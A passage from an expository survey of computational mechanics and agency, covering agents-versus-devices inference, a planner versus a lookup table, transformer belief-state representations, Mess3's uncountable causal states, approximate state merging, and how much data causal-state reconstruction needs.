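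The construction is related to computational mechanics but not part of it. After each sensor value and action, the policy becomes a new transducer, which plays much the same role as a causal state of a channel. But McGregor and colleagues don't assume stationarity, and their sequences start at a definite time. As far as they know, nobody had considered the intentional stance in computational mechanics before.

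### Comparing agents with devices

One way to rank descriptions of a system is by how probable they make its observed behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two types of description this way. A device description specifies the output for each input directly, while an agent description specifies a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Starting from even odds, the paper uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

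They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the type of cell in front of it and to its own last action. With six types of cell and four actions, there are 24 possible situations and $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules. An agent could have one of four goals, each of which was to reach a particular balloon. The researchers chose the triangle's path themselves and compared the two descriptions:

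| Path | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | device | over 100 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | agent | 900 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Follows the walls | device | over 10 million to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient path counts as strong evidence for an agent because the balloon was hard to reach. A simple rule for turning explains the wall-following just as well as a wish to avoid the walls would.

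These results depend on which devices and goals the observer considers. On another path, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The agent description was strongly favoured if it allowed occasional changes of goal, but the device description was favoured if it didn't. None of the four goals was to run in circles, so running in circles could only be evidence against an agent. Random movement was classified as a device, even though neither description predicted it well, because there was no third option. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the result a subjective probability.

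A more general version covers all computable descriptions and halves a description's prior weight for each additional bit of length. Under this prior, describing a clock as an agent has no advantage, because a goal of doing exactly what the clock does is no shorter than a direct description of the clock. The agent description is much shorter for the policy network in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. The network can choose good moves without searching ahead, so it is a purely reactive system, but describing it as a device means listing an enormous number of weights, while the goal of winning at Go can be described briefly.

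If we count every program as a possible device, an agent description can be shorter than the best device description by at most the length of a general planner, however long we observe the system. This is because some programs consist of such a planner and a goal. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run, which would greatly weaken this limit.

### The planner and the lookup table

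AlphaGo's policy network behaves as if it plans ahead, but it doesn't search through future moves. A small example shows that an epsilon-transducer can't distinguish a system that plans from one that only responds as a planner would.

A robot moves along a row of five squares with a charging dock on square 3. At each step it observes its square, then moves left, moves right or stays. One version of the robot is a planner that stores the number 3, works out how far each move would leave it from that square, and chooses the move with the smallest distance. The other version uses a lookup table with five entries: right on squares 1 and 2, stay on square 3, and left on squares 4 and 5.

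A channel's causal states are defined only by its inputs and outputs. The two robots behave identically, so they have the same causal states and transitions, and therefore the same epsilon-transducer. The same is true of any planner and table that behave identically. Here the transducer has only one state, because the action depends only on the present square. The planner's statistical complexity is therefore zero, although it compares several imagined moves at every step.

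Someone who opened the robots could tell them apart. Changing the planner's stored number from 3 to 5 changes its actions on squares 3, 4 and 5, while getting the same result with the table requires rewriting three entries. But if the robot also observes the position of the dock, a table with 25 entries again matches the planner in every case. Recording more about the robots' behaviour could also distinguish them. For example, if the planner takes longer to respond, an observer who counts response time as an output will get a different transducer for each robot. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework also leaves out how a system processes information, which seems important for explaining its delays and errors.

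The relation between behaviour and structure is an open problem in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are. *Agent structure problem*, from the agent foundations research group Dovetail, presents the conjecture that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure, which still needs a formal statement. It cites a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant and a later version by John Wentworth, who offered a bounty for progress.

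The conjecture needs the word "probably" because a lookup table would be a counterexample to anything stronger. Large tables are impractical, however. A table with an entry for every sequence of 20 observations, each with five possible values, would need about 95 trillion entries, while a planner for the same task might be a short program. A proof could exclude such tables by limiting the system's size, but it would also have to deal with compact rules that get good results without planning.

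Dovetail considers either answer useful. If the conjecture is true, researchers could use a system's behaviour to bound how agentic it is. If it is false, some systems could perform well in a wide range of environments without an agent's structure, and Dovetail expects these to be less dangerous.

Computational mechanics can precisely describe a machine's behaviour, but it reveals only a little about the machine's structure. If a deterministic machine would respond differently to some future inputs after two different histories, those histories must have left it in different internal states. The machine therefore needs at least as many internal states as its transducer has causal states. This bound can fail for machines that use chance because, as the neuroscientist Adam Shai explains in Filan's interview, *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, the smallest machine that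 generates a process can be smaller than the smallest one that predicts it. Even where the bound holds, we can't use it to determine whether the internal states contain a plan, a map or entries from a table.

### Belief states inside transformers

To interpret a system's internal states as a model, we need a standard for what counts as one. A participant in Dovetail's research fellowship has asked when we can say that one of two coupled processes is modelling the other. A close match between their states isn't enough. If a lamp turns on after each 1 in the golden mean process and off after each 0, its state matches the process's causal state exactly, but the lamp would copy any other series of 0s and 1s just as well.

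McGregor and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Virgo, Martin Biehl and McGregor, in which we assign a belief to each internal state and check whether each input moves the system to a state with the belief that Bayes' rule requires. The lamp passes this test if "on" stands for the belief that the next symbol is a coin toss and "off" for certainty that it is a 1. It also passes if "on" instead stands for certainty that the next symbol is a 0, which would suit a strictly alternating series. McGregor and colleagues say that such an interpretation requires only fairly weak conditions and is never unique.

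Researchers can test whether a neural network has learned to track hidden states that nobody built into it. Shai, Sarah Marzen and colleagues started this line of work in 2024 with *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*. The residual stream is the set of numbers that a transformer passes from one layer to the next. According to Ehrlich and colleagues, that paper and a 2025 paper by Piotrowski and colleagues showed that transformers tend to represent belief states in these numbers, with similar beliefs close together.

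There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Paul Riechers, who founded the research organisation Simplex with Shai, points out in the interview that predicting each next symbol as well as possible amounts to predicting the whole future as well as possible. This follows from the chain rule of probability, and it means that a predictor that keeps only a summary of the past, updated symbol by symbol, must preserve everything that could matter later. But a transformer can use earlier symbols directly instead of relying on a summary, so the argument doesn't guarantee that it will represent the full belief state at every step, and experiments have to test whether it does.

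Ehrlich and colleagues' experiment shows how such a test works. They fitted a linear function that recovered both agents' belief states from a transformer's activations. They used Bayes' rule to calculate the correct beliefs separately, and checked the function on records they had not used to fit it. The beliefs began to form during the first few hundred training steps, and the fit was almost perfect by step 50,000.

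Such a fit shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. Better evidence of use is that substituting a different belief in the activations shifted the predictions almost completely to match that belief. When Ehrlich and colleagues mixed the two beliefs, the predictions shifted only part of the way, which suggests that the network had learned a general relation between beliefs and predictions rather than memorising particular cases.

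A 2026 paper by Shai and colleagues, *Transformers Learn Factored Representations*, found separate representations for processes that don't interact, and Ehrlich and colleagues extended this result to feedback. Separate representations can be much smaller than a joint one. For ten independent components with three hidden states each, a joint belief state requires 59,048 numbers, while ten separate ones require 20 in total. This reduction can disappear if the record merges several symbols into one, because the observer may no longer be able to update the beliefs separately.

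*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that computational mechanics identifies the states an ideal predictor should distinguish, but doesn't predict whether a network will handle sequences it wasn't trained on. It hypothesises that transformers can generalise if they represent similar states in similar ways, which depends on the network's design as well as on the process.

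Riechers thinks that for neural networks, how beliefs change matters more than the epsilon-machine. At the start of each text, the hidden state is unknown and the network has to infer it, and the process need not be stationary. If it is stationary, the causal states are the belief states that keep recurring once the network has enough information.

None of these results shows that a transformer has goals. Its belief states concern the process that produced the data, which could be something without goals, such as the weather. Even the "agents" in Ehrlich and colleagues' experiment are automata that respond to symbols with fixed probabilities and were given no goals. Changing a belief inside the network changes its forecast of what one of these automata will do next, but doesn't show whether the network would prefer one outcome to another.

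Two agents can also have the same beliefs and want different things. When the forecast gives a 0.8 chance of rain, the owner of the equipment will bring it inside, but a gardener may put the plants out. To locate a goal inside a system, we would need to find something that can change while the system's beliefs stay the same. The stored number 3 in the planner on five squares is a candidate, but it could represent either where the planner believes the dock is or where it wants to go, and the planner would move the same way in both cases.

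## Infinite state sets, approximation and finite data

Most of the machines so far have had between one and five causal states, few enough to find by hand from known probabilities. Nobody knows the probabilities for a real vacuum cleaner, so we would have to estimate its causal states from a finite record. There may also be too many states to list. The environment in the reset-and-hold example had infinitely many, though we could number them. Some models that look just as simple have uncountably many, so even an infinite list would leave some out.

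### Three hidden states, uncountably many causal states

The standard example is Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three states, A, B and C, each with its own symbol. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) study the family it belongs to in detail in *Divergent Predictive States*. At each step, the model moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits the symbol of its new state with probability $\alpha$, and each of the other two symbols with probability $(1-\alpha)/2$. The numbers below are for $x = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.8$.

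An observer sees only the symbols and keeps a belief state, the probabilities of A, B and C. If the probability of A is $p$, the possible move changes it to $0.1 + 0.7p$, and likewise for B and C. The observer then multiplies the probability of the state whose symbol appeared by 0.8 and the other two by 0.1, and rescales all three to add up to 1. Starting from equal probabilities, this gives:

| Symbols so far | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
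|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| AA | 0.940 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| BA | 0.621 | 0.301 | 0.078 |
| CA | 0.621 | 0.078 | 0.301 |

With these settings, no two histories of the same length lead to the same belief. Just before each symbol arrives, every state has a probability between 0.1 and 0.8. Seeing an A multiplies the odds of state A against B or C by eight, which is always enough to make A the most probable state. We can therefore read the last symbol from the belief. Knowing that symbol, we can undo the update to recover the previous belief, then repeat these steps back through the whole history.

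Different beliefs also give different predictions, since the next symbol is an A with probability $0.17 + 0.49p$. Each infinite history is therefore its own causal state, and there are uncountably many. Marzen and Crutchfield (2017) note in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* that grouping finite histories by their predictions often merges none of them, and it merges none here.

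The statistical complexity is infinite, because storing the causal state means storing the entire history, and each symbol adds at least 1.26 bits. This memory provides little information about the future. The past can affect the future only through the hidden state, which has three values, so the mutual information between past and future is at most $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits.

### A dimension in place of a number of bits

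If the statistical complexity is infinite for nearly all such models, it can't be used to compare them. Jurgens and Crutchfield replace it with a dimension. Each belief in Mess3 is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about A, B or C, and together the points usually form a fractal. Suppose we divide the triangle into cells of width $\varepsilon$ and store only which cell the belief is in. As the cells shrink, the entropy of this record grows as

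$$H(\varepsilon) \approx d \log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

The published version lacks the minus sign that would make $d$ positive. When the beliefs are the causal states, $d$ is the statistical complexity dimension. Halving the cell width increases the memory required by about $d$ bits. The dimension is zero for a finite epsilon-machine and at most 2 for a model with three hidden states.

For a model with two hidden states, let $h$ be the entropy rate in bits, and suppose that each symbol shrinks the distance between two nearby beliefs by an average factor of $2^{-\lambda}$. Then $d = h/\lambda$, provided that two beliefs never become equal after different symbols. If they can, $h/\lambda$ is only an upper bound on $d$, and it may be far too high.

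One of Jurgens and Crutchfield's examples shows why the beliefs need checking first. Its two-state model emits fair coin tosses, and each toss shrinks the distances between beliefs to a third. The formula gives $1/\log_2 3$, or about 0.63, which is the dimension of the fractal the beliefs form. But all these beliefs predict the same thing, another fair toss, so the process has one causal state and its true dimension is zero. Jurgens and Crutchfield consider such cases rare and easy to detect, though they leave open the question of when an infinite set of beliefs is minimal.

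A small change in a parameter can also greatly change the number of causal states. If $\alpha$ is exactly 1/3, the symbols carry no information about the hidden state, and Mess3 is a fair three-sided die with one causal state. At almost any other value, however close, it has uncountably many. With $x = 0.1$, raising $\alpha$ from 1/3 to 0.334 changes the probability that a symbol repeats by less than one in a million, so no record of realistic length would be enough to distinguish the two processes.

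### Why approximate states are not unique

The obvious remedy is to merge histories whose predictions are nearly the same, but this does not always give a unique set of states. Suppose the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is 0.50 after one history, 0.54 after a second and 0.58 after a third, and we tolerate differences of up to 0.05. We can merge the first history with the second, or the second with the third, but not the first with the third. Either merge leaves two states and respects the tolerance, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

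Exact equality avoids this problem because two things equal to a third are equal to each other. According to *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, any other optimal predictor is "really a disguised version of the causal states". But two approximate predictors can be equally good and still group histories differently.

In practice, which histories are grouped into one state depends on the clustering algorithm. Brodu offers two. The first compares each history's prediction with the average of each existing cluster, so the result can depend on the order of the data. If it starts with 0.50 and then reads 0.54, their average is 0.52 and 0.58 stays out. If it starts with 0.58 and then reads 0.54, their average is 0.56 and 0.50 stays out. The second merges all histories linked by a chain of small differences in prediction. Its result doesn't depend on the order, but it would merge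 eleven histories with predictions spaced 0.04 apart, from 0.50 to 0.90, into one state.

Merging histories with similar predictions can also destroy unifilarity, the property that the current state and next symbol determine the next state. Two histories in the same state may end up in different states after the same symbol is added to both. Brodu's algorithm needs an extra step to split such states again.

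### When approximate models converge

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) examines when approximate models share a common structure, even if none of them is correct. The question arose from experiments in which separately trained neural networks often develop similar internal representations.

Cifuentes compares two transducers by mapping each state of one to a state of the other. The map has error $\varepsilon$ if, for every state and input, the two transducers' probabilities for the next output and next mapped state differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. The starting probabilities must also agree to within $\varepsilon$. Applying a map with error $\varepsilon_1$ and then one with error $\varepsilon_2$ gives an error of at most $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$, which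 matches the example above, where two steps of 0.04 add up to 0.08.

In general, transducers that behave identically may have no common structure. One example is a device that emits a start symbol and then repeats one random bit forever. One version tosses a single coin to choose the bit. Another tosses two coins, and the user's next input, "left" or "right", selects which result to repeat. The two versions behave identically because the bit is a fair toss whatever the user does. But if the second version's coins came up 0 on the left and 1 on the right, its next output depends on the input, and the first version has no state in which that happens. Cifuentes proves that no transducer can be a simplified version of both with an error below 1/2.

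The result is better for linear transducers, whose state is a list of numbers that need not be probabilities. Every finite hidden Markov model can be written in this form, and three numbers are enough for Mess3, even though it has uncountably many causal states. Cifuentes proves that if two processes are close enough, the smallest linear model of one maps to the smallest linear model of the other with an error proportional to the distance between the processes. The target process must have a finite linear model, and the constant depends on that process. The smallest linear model is unique only up to a change of coordinates, so each number in the list has no fixed meaning on its own.

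For epsilon-transducers, convergence can fail even when two processes are almost indistinguishable. For example, a trick coin might behave like a fair coin unless its first 20 tosses are all 0, which happens about once in a million runs, and then every later toss is 0 too. The fair coin has one causal state, while the trick coin has 22, because its states must count the opening 0s. In one of those 22 states the coin always produces a 0. Mapping that state to the fair coin's single state gives an error of 1/2, however rarely the trick occurs.

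Cifuentes restores convergence with a stricter measure of distance, which compares the predictions after every possible history, however unlikely. The two processes must allow exactly the same histories. The predictions of any two causal states of the target process must also differ by at least some fixed positive amount, which is always true if the process has finitely many causal states. If the distance between the processes is less than half that amount, each causal state of one process maps to a causal state of the other, with an error no greater than the distance between the processes.

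These conditions are harder to meet than they may seem, because the measure covers futures of every length. Take two coins that land heads with probability 0.500 and 0.501. A long enough record would almost always tell them apart, so their distance is 1, the maximum, and the theorem doesn't apply. It does apply to processes with the same transition probabilities and slightly different starting conditions, the kind of example Cifuentes gives. The linear theorem uses a less strict measure, which compares the two processes only from the start and not after every history. This measure also covers futures of every length, so the two coins are again at distance 1. But the linear theorem's proof needs only that each individual sequence has nearly the same probability in both processes, which is true of the two coins.

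### The smallest generator

Even when we can find the causal states exactly, they may not be the states of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Consider a device with two states, A and B, and three symbols:

- From A, it emits a 2 and moves to B with probability 1/2. Otherwise it emits a 1, then tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B.
- From B, it emits a 0 or a 2, each with probability 1/2, and moves to A in either case.

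After a 0, an observer knows that the device is in A. After a 1, the two states are equally likely. A 2 always makes the device change state, so it turns certainty about A into certainty about B, and the reverse, but leaves even odds as they were. The epsilon-machine therefore has three states:

| Causal state | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Probability of 2 | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
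| Certainly A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/7 |
| Certainly B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/7 |
| Even odds | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 4/7 |

More than half the time, the causal state is "even odds", which describes what can be inferred about the device from the record. The device itself is always in either A or B. It stores 0.985 bits, while the smallest predictor stores 1.379 bits.

Someone who opened the device and saw its current state could also predict its output better than the epsilon-machine does. State A never emits a 0 and state B never emits a 1, so knowing the state leaves one bit of uncertainty about the next symbol. An observer who knows only the complete history has 1.286 bits on average. This doesn't contradict the optimality theorems, which cover only models whose states are functions of the history.

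If this device controlled an agent, "What state is the agent in?" would have two correct answers, one for its mechanism and one for the best prediction from its behaviour. The uniqueness theorem applies only to the second. As Jurgens and Crutchfield point out, models that are not unifilar have no corresponding standard smallest form, so even the smallest generator may not be the actual mechanism.

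### Reconstructing the states from a record

The best-known method for estimating an epsilon-machine is causal-state splitting reconstruction, which Cosma Shalizi and Kristina Klinkner developed in the early 2000s. The user supplies a record of symbols, a maximum history length $L$, and a significance level, which is the chance of declaring two identical distributions different. The method then works as follows:

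1. Start with a single state, as though the process were a series of independent tosses.
2. Extend each history by one symbol into the past, and use the record to estimate the probabilities of the next symbol after it.
3. Test whether these probabilities differ significantly from those of the state the history came from. If they don't, leave it there. If they do, move it to another state that it matches, or create a new one. Repeat from step 2 until the histories have length $L$.
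4. Remove any states to which the machine never returns. Then split every state in which the same symbol leads from different histories to different states, and continue until none is left.

On a long record of the golden mean process, the method begins with one state in which a 1 has probability 2/3. In histories of length one, the symbol after a 0 is always 1, but the symbol after a 1 is 1 only half the time, so the method splits the state in two. Longer histories each match one of these two states, so the method stops.

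The tests check only predictions of the next symbol, although causal states are defined by predictions of the whole future. The last step corrects for this by making the machine unifilar, since a unifilar machine that predicts each next symbol correctly also predicts the whole future correctly.

Shalizi and Klinkner prove that the probability of finding the wrong set of states falls to zero as the record grows. They assume that a given history leads to the same probabilities whenever it occurs, that one long record reveals those probabilities, and that the process has finitely many causal states. $L$ must also be large enough that every state contains a history of length at most $L$. For the even process, the histories 0 and 01 are enough. Mess3 has infinitely many causal states, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The method would keep finding more states given more data and longer histories.

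### How long the record has to be

A binary record with a memory of 20 symbols has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible histories. Structure can reduce this number, as in the golden mean process, where only 17,711 histories of length 20 can occur. An agent's histories contain both observations and actions. If each has two possible values, there are $4^{20}$, or about 1.1 trillion, possible histories of 20 steps.

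Each history also has to occur many times. Suppose the probability that the next symbol is 1 is 0.50 after one history and 0.54 after another. At a significance level of 5 per cent, a standard test needs about 2,400 occurrences of each history to detect this difference four times out of five. If all binary histories of length 20 were equally common, this would require about 2.5 billion symbols, or 80 years of data at one symbol per second. A million symbols would be enough only for histories of up to eight symbols.

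Running so many tests also produces false alarms. If all 1,048,576 histories had identical predictions, about 52,000 would still fail a test at the 5 per cent level by chance. A stricter level prevents most of them but requires even more data to find real differences.

These numbers also matter for the study of 15,000 Twitter users described earlier. With 28 weeks of training data, each user's record had about 15,300 symbols. That is enough to detect a difference of 0.04 only if the histories are no more than two symbols long, even if all histories are equally common. Larger differences take less data to detect, but some machines may have been simple because the records were short rather than because the users were predictable.

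### Other methods and larger systems

Strelioff and Crutchfield (2014), in *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes*, replace the series of tests with a comparison of whole machines. They use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each machine in a collection is, given the record. These probabilities show how uncertain the structure is, which selecting a single machine would hide. But the number of candidates grows quickly with the number of states. In a five-state machine with two symbols, each state can either never emit a given symbol or move to any of the five states when it does. That allows $6^{10}$ arrangements, or about 60 million, though many are duplicates or unusable. For ten states, there are more than $10^{20}$.

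Kernel methods are designed for measurements such as speed or voltage, which rarely take exactly the same value twice. They predict what follows one history from what followed similar ones, giving closer matches more weight. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* represents each prediction as a point in an abstract space, which allows a continuous range of causal states. The method worked on simulated processes, including a chaotic flow with added noise and a process with uncountably many causal states.

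The largest computation used local causal states, the version for fields in space and time. In *DisCo* (2019), Rupe and colleagues applied them to 89.5 terabytes of simulated climate data, which 1,024 supercomputer nodes processed in 6.6 minutes. The program first had to cluster similar light cones, so the states depend partly on the clustering method. The short running time shows that computing power is not always the main obstacle. But an individual agent provides only one history at a time, without the huge number of examples of the same local behaviour that a field provides.

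### Where the guarantees end

The uniqueness theorem requires the exact probabilities, but not finite memory or a finite number of states. To recover the states from data, we need the stronger assumptions of the splitting method. Agents often violate these assumptions, and no one appears to have proved a comparable guarantee for a system that is continuous, changing and only partly observed.

With continuous measurements, the user must decide how similar two histories have to be for one to count as evidence about the other. Brodu calls this the kernel width and found that the best value depends on what the results are for. Someone classifying brain recordings and someone forecasting them could therefore obtain different states from the same data.

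If the agent changes, the researcher can analyse only a recent stretch of the record, short enough for the agent's habits to stay the same but long enough for each history to recur. For binary histories of length eight, the standard used above requires about 614,000 symbols, or a week of data at one symbol per second. A vacuum cleaner that changed its habits every few days would never produce enough symbols between changes. The learner that counts its observations is an even harder case, because it never returns to the same state.

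Observing only part of a process can increase its number of causal states from finite to infinite. Mess3 has uncountably many causal states when we record only its symbols. If we could also record its hidden state, there would be only three, and the splitting method would find them. A researcher who records a vacuum cleaner's movements but not its memory may face the same problem.
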